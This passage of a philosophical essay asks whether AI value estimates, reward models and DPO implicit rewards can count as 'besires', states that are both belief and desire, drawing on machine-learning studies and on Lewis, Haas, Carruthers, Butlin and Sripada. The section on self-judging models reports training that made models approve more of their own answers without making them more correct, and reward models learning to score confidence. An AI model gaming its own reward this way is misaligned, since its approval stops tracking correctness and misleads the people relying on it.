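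DPO can even make preferred answers less likely. If A's probability falls to half its original value and B's to an eighth, the margin is still 0.139 and the predicted preference still 53.5 percent. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that developers should expect such declines when they first train the reference model on the preferred answers, as is common. A model's predictions about all possible pairs together determine its policy, but a single correct prediction that people prefer A doesn't show whether the model will write A more or less often than before.

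An experiment with graphs shows that a language model can judge answers accurately even when it can't produce them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a small language model on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. On new graphs, its implicit reward was higher for the correct route 99.3 percent of the time, but the model wrote no correct routes, even for the graphs in its training data.

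Razin and colleagues prove that a model can prefer right answers and still rarely produce them, because the implicit reward depends on the relative change in an answer's probability. With β at 0.1, a model can prefer every right answer by a margin of 1 even if training makes right answers no more than about 22,000 times as likely as before. If the reference model produced one once in a trillion attempts, the trained model might produce one only once in 45 million. A defender of besires can say that the implicit reward does move the model toward right answers, but too weakly to matter. That is fair, but it means that what the model writes depends mostly on habits it had before preference training.

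### How well implicit rewards generalise

Implicit rewards usually predict preferences less well than separate reward models do, and Razin and colleagues investigated why. They trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same data and with the same loss. In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers expressed agreement and the others expressed disagreement, each in one of four wordings. Both kinds learned these perfectly. When they were tested on paraphrased answers, the separate reward models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2 percent of the time.

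A score of 2 percent is far worse than guessing, so the implicit rewards had mostly reversed. A separate reward model calculates its score from the network's hidden state, which largely reflects what an answer means, whereas an implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Making one wording of "I agree" more likely can make other wordings of it less likely, and making one wording of "I disagree" less likely can make the others more likely.

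In tests on ordinary chat data, implicit rewards again did worse than separate reward models when the answers had been paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model chose correctly between two answers 55.4 percent of the time, compared with 70.0 percent for a separate Skywork reward model of the same size. The two models had different training data, so the gap may not be entirely due to how the reward is calculated.

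The paraphrase experiment weakens the case for a besire, a single state that is both a belief and a desire. Someone who believes that helping is right doesn't stop believing it when we call it "assisting". The language models contained the information needed to treat the paraphrases alike, since separate reward models built from them did so. But the implicit reward, which is tied to behaviour, didn't reflect that information, and it resembled an attachment to certain phrases more than a view about agreeing.

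### Models that judge their own answers

A language model can also judge answers in words, and developers can then train it on its own judgments. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer out of 5. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one three times. They paired the answers with the highest and lowest average scores, trained the model on these pairs with DPO, and repeated the process with the trained model.

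| | Agreement with human rankings when judging | Win rate of its answers against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 78.7% | 9.9% |
| After one round of self-training | 80.4% | 15.4% |
| After two rounds | 81.7% | 20.4% |

The model improved at both tasks, even though the self-training data contained no new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it had become better at following instructions in general, including instructions to judge. The two abilities need not depend on the same internal state, just as fitness training can improve someone's tennis and football even though they are separate skills. The answers also more than doubled in average length, which may have led GPT-4 to prefer them when it did the comparisons. Human comparisons showed the same trend, but the researchers made these themselves, on only 50 prompts. They expected the gains to level off eventually.

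If a model's verdicts and its answers came from a single evaluation, its two internal reward models should agree. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model the same kind of self-training, then compared its verdicts in words with its implicit rewards for the same pairs of answers. In all three rounds, the two disagreed on 48 to 53 percent of pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

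A poor judge may be part of the problem. DPO has just fitted the implicit reward to the previous round's verdicts, so it mostly repeats them on that round's pairs. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the new judge may disagree with those verdicts because it has improved. But if both the old and the new judge were fairly accurate, they should still agree well over half the time, so the verdicts were probably close to random. A stronger judge, like the one Yuan and colleagues trained, might agree with its own implicit rewards more often. *Semantic Voting* (2025) warns that self-judging requires a model to be good at evaluation, and that models tend to favour their own answers.

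The researchers then added a penalty for disagreement between the two reward models and used only the pairs on which the models agreed. This made the two more consistent and improved the model's win rate by 14 percent. Developers can therefore bring judging and answering closer together by training for agreement, which sharing weights had not produced.

Training a model on its own verdicts can also make it approve more of its answers without making more of them correct. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems with reasoning suppressed, using their own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers the models approved rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct stayed at 20 percent.

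The models judged much better when they had to commit to their own answer first. A judge that only assessed the given answer accepted about 72 percent of wrong answers, even when the prompt told it to recompute the result. A judge that first committed to its own answer accepted only 1.2 percent, although it could still see the answer it was judging. Using these verdicts as the reward kept wrong answers from passing throughout training. The same weights can thus give opposite verdicts on the same answer, depending on the order of the steps. A person who is talked into an error she would have avoided by working alone has changed her belief, but the same weights can still produce either verdict, which makes it hard to say which one is the model's own evaluation.

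In the simplest theory of self-rewarding, presented in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives its own answer, so the model doesn't have to judge the answer in words. Suppose a model writes A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. With β at 1, the ideal policy after one round writes A 69 percent of the time, whether or not A is correct. Such rewards have sometimes beaten trained reward models on reasoning tasks, presumably because a model's most probable answer is often right. But this training adds no evidence about what people prefer or what is true, so it can't correct a model that is confidently wrong.

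### Rewards extracted from ordinary language models

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that any language model that has learned to predict text already contains a good reward model. The paper treats the model's logits as action values and uses the Bellman equation to derive a reward for each token, called the *endogenous reward*. The rewards for a whole answer add up to the logarithm of the answer's probability plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so among answers to the same prompt, more probable ones get a higher total reward.

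The method, which needs no further training, chose the better answer on RM-Bench 70.2 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for a Skywork reward model trained on preferences. On the hardest comparisons, it was right 49.4 percent of the time, no better than guessing and far behind the newer Skywork model. The 70.2 percent score also came from a model already tuned to follow instructions, so it doesn't show how much a model learns about good answers from predicting text alone.

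*LC-ERD* (2026) goes further and describes the extracted reward as capturing the "logical consistency of the data", but people also write illogical things. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. We want a language model to be able to describe the misconception, but not to state it as true in half its answers on the subject. If the misconception and the truth were equally common in the training text and equally easy to put into words, a reward based on probability would score them the same.

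Training a mathematics model on the endogenous reward still raised its average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8 percent. Li, Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to the way errors build up. A model that picks one token at a time sometimes picks a bad one, and the rest of its answer gets worse. In their example, before this training, the model drifted into nonsense and began writing computer code. Rewarding answers that are probable as a whole makes such errors rarer. In theory, a second round of training adds nothing, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward extracted from it. The researchers also warn that a model could reward itself for its own biases.

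The extracted reward also changes with the prompt. When the prompt described an academic setting, the score matched academic preferences 77 percent of the time. When the prompt described entertainment, the score matched academic preferences only 30 percent of the time, but matched entertainment preferences 72 percent of the time. Li, Xu and colleagues see this as a way to personalise AI systems. It also suggests that the reward extracted from a pretrained model is mainly a prediction of what would be written in a given setting, rather than a reflection of the model's own goals.

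## Theories that build desire out of reward and predicted value

Whether a value estimate could be a desire depends partly on what a desire is. Some philosophers think that wanting something amounts to believing it is good, though David Lewis, who sided with Hume, argued that this view conflicts with the mathematics of rational belief. Others explain desire with the same notions of reward and expected value that engineers use. If either kind of theory is right, a trained value estimate might be a desire as well as a prediction.

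### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

In *Desire as Belief* (1988), Lewis imagines a university department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is an old friend of yours, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane against all your desires, because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. A Humean has to say that some desire moved you after all, perhaps a calm one that you didn't notice. An anti-Humean can answer that this desire was just your belief that hiring Meane would be good.

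Lewis turned the anti-Humean's answer into an equation. Let C(A) be your *credence* in A, which is how strongly you believe it on a scale from 0 to 1, and let V(A) be how much you desire A, on the same scale. Lewis writes Å, or "A-halo", for the proposition that A is good. The *desire-as-belief thesis* is then

$$V(A) = C(\text{Å})$$

On this view, if you are 70 percent sure that hiring Meane would be good, your desire to hire Meane has a strength of 0.7. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) quotes Lewis as treating several descriptions of the view as equivalent, including one on which some states are "at once beliefs and desires". The view therefore covers such states, known as besires, or at least those whose strength as desires equals their strength as beliefs.

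Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, give a short version of Lewis's argument. It assumes that people revise their credences in the standard way, so that after learning A, your credence in anything else becomes your old credence in it given A. It also assumes that learning A doesn't change how desirable A is, which Bradley and List call the *invariance requirement*. This is natural because V(A) already measures how good you expect things to be if A is true. If the thesis holds both before and after you learn A, then

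$$C(\text{Å} \mid A) = V_A(A) = V(A) = C(\text{Å})$$

where V<sub>A</sub>(A) is how much you desire A after learning that it is true. The first step applies the thesis after you have learned A, the second is invariance, and the third applies the thesis before you learned it. So your credence that hiring Meane would be good must be the same whether or not you assume that Meane gets the job.

That may be true of you on Monday, but new evidence can easily make it false. Suppose you think that Meane is as likely as not to get the job, that this is as likely as not to be good, and that the two are independent. You then give each of the four combinations a credence of 0.25. On Tuesday you learn that the dean has the final say and, because of terrible judgment, will appoint Meane only if doing so would be bad. This rules out the combination in which Meane gets the job and it is good, and leaves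 the other three at 1/3 each. Your credence that appointing Meane would be good is now 1/3, so by the thesis your desire also has a strength of 1/3. If you then hear that Meane got the job, your credence and your desire both fall to 0. But by the invariance requirement, that news shouldn't have changed your desire.

*General Dynamic Triviality Theorems* (Russell and Hawthorne, 2015) derives an even stranger result, that anyone who obeyed the thesis and always updated in the standard way would have to be certain that whatever isn't good is true. Similar problems affect much weaker principles, including the seemingly obvious one that if you learn that A is good, A should be good news to you. A can't be news to someone who already knows it, and under standard updating even this principle implies that nothing good is ever true. Results like these may therefore reveal more about measuring desire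 by the value of news than about whether beliefs can motivate.

### When all value rests on one proposition

On Tuesday, your desire should depend on how likely it is that appointing Meane would be good *if the dean does it*, and that likelihood is 0. Huw Price replied to Lewis in 1989 with a conditional version of the thesis:

$$V(A) = C(\text{Å} \mid A)$$

Hearing that Meane got the job doesn't change this conditional credence, so the proof no longer works. As Hájek and Pettit explain, Lewis pointed out in 1996 that the original thesis combines this equation with the claim that C(Å | A) = C(Å), and he blamed that claim for the contradiction.

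The conditional version turns out to be less of a threat to Hume than it looks. Take a possible world w, described in complete detail. The description settles whether w is good, so your credence that w is good, given w, must be 1 or 0, whatever else you believe. Let G be the proposition that the actual world is one of those that get a 1. In standard decision theory, the desirability of A is the average desirability of the worlds where A is true, weighted by how likely each one is given A. Therefore

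$$V(A) = \sum_w C(w \mid A)\,V(w) = C(G \mid A)$$

All value now rests on G, and you want anything else only as much as you would expect G if you got it.

Someone can satisfy this equation by caring about only one thing. A gambler who wants only to pay off a debt tonight will want each bet exactly to the degree that it seems likely to clear the debt. Lewis (1996), in *Desire as Belief II*, reads Hume as holding that belief is the slave of desire, and the gambler's beliefs fit that description. Lewis called the view that every possible person must desire G *Desire by Necessity*, and accepted that it would be a kind of anti-Humeanism. But it isn't the kind at issue, because people would desire G whatever they believed, and they would still use their beliefs only to work out how to get it.

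Desire by Necessity may have problems of its own. *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* shows that the thesis is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. This result doesn't affect the gambler, who just happens to care about one thing.

An AI system's value estimates have the same form when a task can only succeed or fail, because the value of an action is then the probability of success after it. If G is "the task succeeds" and A is "the system takes this action", the value is C(G | A). This number is both the probability of success and how much a system that cared only about success would want to take the action. It remains both as the system updates on evidence, which a language model solving a problem does by Bayes' rule at every token. So Lewis's proof doesn't show that one number can't be both a probability and a degree of desire.

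But this number isn't a counterexample to Hume either, because it depends on which outcome is rewarded. A step that gives a language model an 80 percent chance of the right answer has a value of 0.8 if right answers are rewarded and 0.2 if wrong ones are.

Most rewards aren't just 1 or 0. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) argues that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness, and that both Humeans and their opponents can accept this. An example from Russell and Hawthorne shows why desire shouldn't depend only on the chance that something is good. A box almost certainly contains a barely good pair of socks, but it might contain a deadly python. If the socks are worth 1, the python is worth −1,000 and the chance of a python is 1 percent, the box is 99 percent likely to be good but has an expected value of about −9. A value estimate learned from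 many such boxes would also be about −9.

### Replies that defend the original thesis

Bradley and List defend a version of Lewis's original equation by questioning invariance. They separate facts, such as who gets the job, from evaluations, such as what would make an appointment good. If your credences about the two are independent, learning more facts never brings the thesis into conflict with invariance. The conflict arose in the example because the news about the dean linked the appointment to its being bad. They argue that, given this link, hearing of the appointment unsurprisingly lowers your opinion of it, so we have no reason to insist on invariance.

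A Humean can answer that on Tuesday you already knew what you would think of the appointment if it happened. If V(A) measures how good you expect things to be given A, it should have fallen to 0 on Tuesday. The separation between facts and evaluations also doesn't suit value estimates, because a system that learns from reward has to treat facts as evidence about what is worth pursuing.

In *Doing What Is Best*, Piller is suspicious of Lewis's argument because it seems to prove too much. It would apply to any belief that might guide desire, including an egoist's belief about what is good for her, and even a belief about which option has the highest expected utility. Yet a rational person who correctly works out which option is best will want to take it. In *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, Campbell (2017) goes further, arguing that the proof relies on a false assumption. Most critics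 have accepted the proof but disputed its importance.

Hájek and Pettit accept the proof but point out that Lewis keeps the proposition "A is good" fixed while a person's credences change. If what is good depends partly on the person's own state of mind, that proposition can change along with the credences, and the contradiction disappears. Lewis thought this solution too easy, because nothing would entitle us to read the shifting proposition as meaning that A is *objectively* good. An AI system's value estimates shift in this way, because what they predict depends on the system's policy.

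### Reward as the basis of desire

The most widely held theory explains desire by motivation. *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) contrasts it with a tradition going back to Aristotle, which holds that to desire something is to see it as good. Theories based on reward learning can draw on both, because reinforcement learning systems act on evaluations.

In *Reinforcement Learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Julia Haas illustrates reward and expected value with a cup of coffee. Drinking the coffee is rewarding, while grinding the beans has only expected value. If grinding, brewing and drinking follow one another like the three rooms of the corridor, a person or robot that learns in this way will come to value them at 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The estimate of 0.81 helps to explain why the learner walks over to the grinder, and it will fall if the grinder breaks.

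The *reward theory of desire*, which Timothy Schroeder proposed in 2004 and later defended with Nomy Arpaly, holds that to want something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward. Roughly, this means that when someone perceives or thinks that she has it, her brain's reward system responds to it as a reward. On this theory, the estimate of 0.81 is not a desire. Schroeder and Arpaly present the theory as a discovery about what desire is, like the discovery that water is H₂O. Stronger desires move us more because they produce stronger reward signals, which have more effect on the parts of the brain that control movement. The theory also allows for desires that no action could satisfy, such as wanting your team to have won yesterday.

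In the coffee example, the desire would be whatever makes drinking coffee rewarding. The estimates for grinding and brewing would be closer to beliefs about how soon that reward will come. The estimate of 1 for drinking is also a prediction of the reward, and it could be wrong if someone had secretly replaced the beans with bad-tasting ones.

Haas notes that the dopamine neurons central to the theory respond when things turn out better or worse than expected. If someone fully expects a cup of coffee, drinking it should then produce hardly any signal, though she may want it as much as ever. Schroeder and Arpaly can reply that the desire is the lasting capacity to treat coffee as a reward, not the signal at a particular moment.

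A more obvious gap is that the theory doesn't cover things people want only as a means to something else, such as catching a bus, which make up most of what they want on an ordinary day. Schroeder accepts this and writes that "Intrinsic desire will be desire enough." That limit is reasonable for a theory of intrinsic desire, but it has an odd result for machines. If engineers remove the reward function from a coffee-making robot after training, the robot still makes coffee every morning, guided by its value estimates, but it has nothing that counts as a desire under the theory. A defender might say that the robot now acts from habit, as people sometimes do.

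### Expected value as desire

Haas's own *valuational theory* covers desires for the means as well as the end. It holds that to desire something is to attribute either reward or expected value to it, through processes below the level of conscious thought. All three estimates in the coffee example could then be desires. The estimate of 0.81 would also be a prediction that experience can correct, so it would have the main features of both a belief and a desire. But grinding has value only because of the coffee, so the estimate would be at most a derived besire.

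The definition seems too broad. A critic that nobody uses after training would still attribute an expected value to every state it is given. Llama would also be attributing expected values when it tracked another agent's action values. Haas could reply that the organism itself has to attribute the value, and that a number counts only if the organism uses it to choose. That seems right, but then whether a number is a desire depends on how it is connected to behaviour as well as on what it predicts.

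Expected values also have no natural zero. If an engineer added 5 to every estimate in a coffee-making Q-learner, some negative values would become positive. The robot's choices would stay the same, so it would be strange if its dislikes had become desires. Haas probably needs to compare each option's value with those of the alternatives, or with what the system would otherwise expect.

Haas thinks we may eventually replace the everyday notion of desire with reward and expected value, which could help explain puzzles such as weakness of will. In that case, whether the estimate of 0.81 is "really" a desire would just be a question about how to use the word. We could still ask whether the estimate would lose its influence if drinking coffee stopped being rewarding, and in a system that is still learning, it would.

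The boundary between belief and desire may be less sharp on the belief side too. When experimenters show a person a face in one eye and a house in the other, the person sees the two images alternately. Haas cites experiments in which people were more likely to see an image associated with reward, and argues that perception serves action as well as accuracy. The experiments show that reward can influence perception, which we expect to track the world, but they don't show that seeing an image makes a person want something.

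The *valuationist model* of Chandra Sripada (2025) also gives valuation a central place in how people decide what to do, and Sripada has argued separately that options compete in a common currency of value. The estimated value of coffee would then compete with that of tea or another ten minutes in bed, and it would function as a desire by making the person more likely to choose coffee. But Sripada also holds that the reward function can't be learned, which would make the estimate a derived desire that tracks the reward function but doesn't set it.

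The brain may not have a single common currency, which is a difficulty for theories that rely on one. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, notes that largely separate networks process good and bad, and prefers to speak of a common scale. The reply is that choosing only requires good and bad to be comparable, and Carruthers agrees that they are.

### Desire as a state that learns

In a chapter of *The Nature of Desire*, Peter Railton treats learning as part of what beliefs and desires are. On Railton's view, to want coffee is to regard the prospect of it favourably, in a way that prompts and guides efforts to get it. If drinking the coffee is worse than expected, that feedback weakens the favourable attitude, much as a negative TD error lowers a value estimate.

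The estimate for coffee would then be only part of a desire. The desire also includes the efforts that the estimate guides, and these can fail to follow, as they seem to in the depressed woman who thinks she should ring her friend. A desire in Railton's sense therefore combines features of belief and desire without being a besire on the strict reading of unity. The estimate would be the part most like a belief.

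Some desires don't seem to weaken with disappointment. People with addictions, for example, may go on craving a drug they no longer enjoy. Railton can answer that desires should respond to experience as beliefs should respond to evidence, and that addiction damages this responsiveness, as delusions do in the case of belief. This answer works well for cravings, which most people regard as disorders, but less well for someone who still wants to write a great novel after three bad ones, because we may admire her for it.

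### Valence as evaluation or command

In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers builds desire out of *valence*, the pleasant or unpleasant side of emotions, moods, pains and felt desires. When someone considers having coffee, she imagines drinking it, and her brain responds with some degree of pleasure. That pleasure becomes part of what she imagines, and the combined image is her desire for coffee. When nothing conflicts with her existing goals, she generally chooses the option that produces the best overall response.

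Carruthers argues that pleasure represents *adaptive value*, which is roughly how much something promotes survival and reproduction. Evolution fixed the value of some things, such as drinking when thirsty. Other things acquire value by predicting these. When an apple is more pleasant than expected, the brain raises the value it stores for apples. On this account, pleasure influences choice and learning because it carries information about value, so it can represent that value correctly or incorrectly.

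This contradicts the usual account of direction of fit. Suppose a virus makes you vomit all night after you eat chicken salad, and for weeks the thought of chicken disgusts you. On Carruthers's account, your aversion is mistaken because it represents harmless chicken as bad, whereas the usual account says it can be inconvenient but not mistaken. Nora's desire for tea could be wrong in the same way if tea no longer did her any good. On Carruthers's account, only intentions and the urges that come with desires have the function of changing the world.

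If a trained value estimate for coffee produced the pleasure of thinking about it, Carruthers would count that pleasure as the core of a desire. The pleasure would represent value by its intensity, as a column of mercury represents temperature by its height, so it would have a belief's direction of fit without being an ordinary belief. It would resemble a besire, except that Carruthers thinks valence motivates us only indirectly, by affecting decisions, which produce intentions, which move us to act. A Humean will therefore ask why the decision process favours pleasant options, and may say that this preference is the real source of motivation.

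Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward defend the opposite view, *imperativism*, on which valence is a command. A pleasant experience contains the instruction "more of me!", and an unpleasant one contains "less of me!". A command is neither true nor false, so the pleasure of drinking coffee would be like a desire and not at all like a belief. An estimate of the coffee's pleasantness would be a separate prediction of the command's strength. The view is attractive because it immediately explains why pleasure motivates us.

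Carruthers replies that valence must at least be a pushmi-pullyu representation, because it carries information about value whatever else it does. If it represents value, we can explain learning and choice without adding a command. There is also some evidence that valence doesn't include a command. Brain activity associated with valence occurs mainly outside the regions that plan actions and maintain goals. People also find it hard to look away from a gruesome accident, although an experience that commanded "less of me!" should make them look away.

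The evidence from the brain is suggestive at best. An instruction to get more of an experience is much more general than an instruction to move an arm, so it might not belong in a region for planning movement. An imperativist could also say that curiosity keeps people looking at the accident even though the unpleasantness motivates them to look away. The argument from simplicity is stronger, but Carruthers leaves out the command by relying on a decision process that already does the same job, turning higher value into action.

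Moods are the main difficulty for Carruthers. Barlassina and Hayward argue that a depressed person can feel bad without representing any particular thing as bad. Carruthers answers that depression is directed at the world in general, as when the person looks at a blue sky or a bank of azaleas and thinks "Meh!" But Carruthers concedes that not feeling pleasure is different from feeling bad, so the example alone doesn't show what the depressed person represents as bad.

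### Butlin's conditions for evaluating something

In the May 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Patrick Butlin sets this dispute aside and asks what an AI system would need, apart from consciousness, in order to have experiences that feel good or bad. Butlin proposes two conditions for a state to evaluate something. The *input condition* is that the state tracks how good or bad the thing is. Butlin presents this condition as a question, since the state may track value by tracking some ordinary descriptive property. The *output condition* is that the state motivates a suitable action.

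The steering test left "suitable" vague, and the output condition clarifies it by requiring that the action be a way of treating something as good or bad. If an animal has been conditioned to turn left at a certain junction, reaching the junction causes the turn, but turning left isn't a way of treating the junction as good or bad. Pulling a hand away from a bruise, going back to a beautiful view and retreating from a cobra do meet the condition. The action can also come later, if the experience teaches the animal to seek or avoid something. The nervous tennis player fails the condition, because serving a double fault out of fear isn't a way of pursuing double faults.

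Butlin tentatively adds that an evaluating state should feed into further thinking rather than cause action directly. In deployment, AlphaGo receives no reward and does not learn, but its value network guides its search. Butlin therefore treats the network's outputs as candidates for the kind of evaluation found in pleasant and unpleasant experiences, although they would also have to be conscious to be experiences.

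A DQN's action values are less promising. They come at the end of the network's processing and lead straight to action. Butlin compares them to feelings of motivation, which differ from finding something pleasant. A person can feel driven to check her phone without any pleasant thought of what she will find there.

A third case is a reward that is used only in training. A simple network processes its input and produces an output before the training algorithm uses the reward to change the weights. The reward comes too late to affect how the network processed that input, so the network can't have used it to evaluate the input. Butlin notes that this doesn't apply to systems that receive earlier rewards as part of their input. In *algorithm distillation*, for example, a network is given a record of past observations, actions and rewards, and can use it to choose what to do next.

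A coffee-making robot could be built in any of these ways. If it imagined holding a full cup, rated that scene and then planned how to reach it, its rating would meet Butlin's conditions about as well as AlphaGo's does. If it only computed a value of 0.81 for pressing the grinder's button and then pressed it, the value would be more like an urge. If a critic had used the same figure to train a policy and engineers had then deleted the critic, the finished robot would not use that figure to evaluate coffee.

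One objection is that nothing can be good or bad for a machine, because only living things that maintain themselves have interests. Butlin replies that animals have good and bad experiences connected with things other than their own survival, such as reproduction, and that a machine could reproduce the internal processes behind those experiences. This answers the claim that such experiences must serve self-maintenance, but it will not persuade someone who thinks the internal processes matter only because they belong to a living body.

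It is also hard to say where further thinking begins. A DQN has to compare its action values before it acts, and a very short search in AlphaGo might do little more than that. One reason to care about the difference comes from *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023), which argues that systems that search ahead with a model of their environment can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons. AlphaGo's estimate of a position can count in favour of a move, and the search can still find a better one.

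Butlin's proviso therefore favours different systems from the ones that come closest to being besires. A DQN's action values do well on the looser reading of unity. AlphaGo's estimates do better as evaluations because the program weighs them before it moves, but for the same reason it can rate a position highly and never play towards it.

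## The argument that these states only serve an external objective

AlphaGo's value network estimates who is likely to win from each position, but the program's designers decided that winning was what counted. A Humean can build a general argument on this division of labour:

1. Training fits value estimates to reward, and reward models to human judgments.
2. Something other than the estimate settles what counts as reward, or what people approve of.
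3. A state that gets its force from a separate end is either a derived desire or a belief about means.
4. So value estimates and reward models are not besires.

The argument has a gap. Its opening steps concern what an estimate has to match, but its third step concerns what gives a state its power to move a system, which can be something else. A weather forecast has to match the rain, but if it leads Nora to take an umbrella, its power to move her comes from her wish to stay dry. The Humean therefore also has to show that value estimates and reward models get their power to move a system from some end outside themselves.

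The conclusion is also too strong for anyone who allows derived besires, though these are no threat to Hume.

### Estimates with nothing outside them to match

Most, but not all, of the systems described so far satisfy the first step of the argument. Samuel's checkers program could drift toward evaluations that agreed with one another but had little to do with winning. A language model rewarded for answers to which it already assigns high probability also has no outside standard. A reward model built on Gemma inherits its high scores for "Love" from a language model that had not yet been trained on anyone's preferences.

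These exceptions don't help a defender of besires much. A state that doesn't answer to an outside standard isn't corrected by one either, so it does badly on the tracking test. The inherited liking for "Love" may well influence what a chatbot learns, but it works like a bare preference that the training data rarely change.

### Can learning change what counts as reward?

In the May 2026 talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Chandra Sripada defends the claim that no learning process can revise the standard it learns by. Suppose an agent's reward function ranks cheese above grapes. The agent might end up with grapes by accident or because its value estimates are wrong, but if its estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it will always choose the cheese. It will never learn from experience that grapes are better, though it can learn better ways of getting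 cheese.

Sripada takes this to be a general fact about machine learning. A learning system has parameters, which learning adjusts, and an objective function, which determines whether an adjustment is an improvement. In reinforcement learning, the parameters are those of the value estimates and the policy, and the reward function determines the objective. Sripada concludes that an agent with a bad reward function isn't truly responsible for the bad things it does, and that the same would be true of people if they turned out to be reinforcement learners.

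Engineers could add a second learning process that chooses the reward function. Sripada replies that this process would need a higher-order reward function, which would be just as fixed. Engineers could also reward the agent for doing "whatever morality requires" and let it work out what that is. But another agent might start with a reward for doing whatever its selfish interests require. Even if it concluded through reasoning that deceiving people is wrong, that conclusion would not affect what it did.

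Opponents of Hume will say that this example assumes what they deny, since they think a moral conclusion can move someone who had no earlier desire to be moral. They are right that the example doesn't settle the matter for people. The selfish agent is Humean by construction, because its designers made it choose only by predicted reward, and so it ignores its moral conclusion.

Sripada also considers whether agents with different reward functions might come to agree about what to aim for, just as people can come to agree about probabilities. Two people who start with different opinions about a coin will agree after seeing enough tosses, unless one of them began with complete certainty. Sripada replies that opinions about the coin correspond to value estimates, which do converge. The reward function corresponds instead to the rule for scoring forecasts, such as the squared gap between the probability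 and the result, and no number of coin tosses changes that rule.

The reply works for any single learning process, but developers routinely train reward functions too. A reward model is a reward function produced by training, and developers revise it by collecting more human judgments. It sets the standard for a chatbot's training, although it was itself trained to match those judgments. Sripada allows for something similar in people. A child who enjoys athletic displays and the company of Dad and friends becomes attached to the Detroit Lions, an American football team, and the team's wins then become rewarding. On Sripada's account, only the basis for such attachments has to be innate. That is more plausible than a fixed list of rewards, but it means that learning can produce something the fan wants for its own sake.

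The argument about besires still holds, because it depends only on the claim that a value estimate doesn't set its own standard, whether that standard was innate, written by an engineer or learned elsewhere.

### When the standard already contains beliefs

However, the standard may reflect more than what people ultimately want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's ultimate goals with things they want only as means, and that people's beliefs about how to achieve those goals distort the reward function. For example, the designers of the can-collecting robot might add a small reward for docking because they think docking leads to more cans.

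De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a formula that keeps the two apart. The value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o) plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Miriam gets a flu vaccination. She doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake, so r(o) is 0. Suppose having the flu is worth −10 to her and not having it is worth 0. She thinks the vaccination lowers her risk from 20 percent to 5 percent. Its impact is (−10 × 0.05) − (−10 × 0.20) = 1.5, so she values it at 1.5.

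An AI system that inferred a reward function from Miriam's choices might conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. It could then keep arranging vaccinations for her even if she became immune to the flu. Miriam's desire was derived, but the system would have learned only the value of 1.5 and not the reason for it. A reward model can have the same problem. If raters choose confident answers because they think confident people are usually right, the model may learn to score confidence highly without learning why the raters liked it. So even when a reward model's scores come from people's ends, they may no longer depend on those ends.

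### Reward as evidence of something else

Paul de Font-Reaulx's *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) disputes the usual view of reward. Theories of human motivation require reward to be both a simple signal that the brain can learn from, such as the response to a sweet taste, and what people are ultimately trying to get. If people are ultimately trying to get that signal, they pursue science and love only for the sake of such responses, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggers them. If reward is instead the achievement of goals that people acquire later, how they learned those goals still needs an explanation, and that learning would need a target of its own.

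De Font-Reaulx distinguishes the signal from what the mind is trying to obtain. The signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, *basic value*, which the mind tries to estimate and obtain. Similarly, in vision, light on the retina changes your estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not your retina.

In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u<sub>θ</sub>(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. The agent can't see θ, but it receives an observation o after every step, and the probability of each observation depends on θ. It starts with a probability b(θ) for each hypothesis and updates by Bayes' rule:

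$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto P(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta)\; b_t(\theta)$$

The agent's value estimate is then the average over all the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the observation is itself the quantity the agent seeks.

The agent doesn't have to use Bayes' rule. It can put the observation into the usual TD update in place of the reward, and its estimates will still converge to the correct values if the observation is right on average:

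$$\mathbb{E}[\,o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}\,] = u_{\theta^*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here θ* is the true parameter. The result also assumes that the agent keeps a separate estimate for every state, as in the corridor. If a meal with a basic value of 1 produces a signal of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, the noise averages out and the estimate approaches 1.

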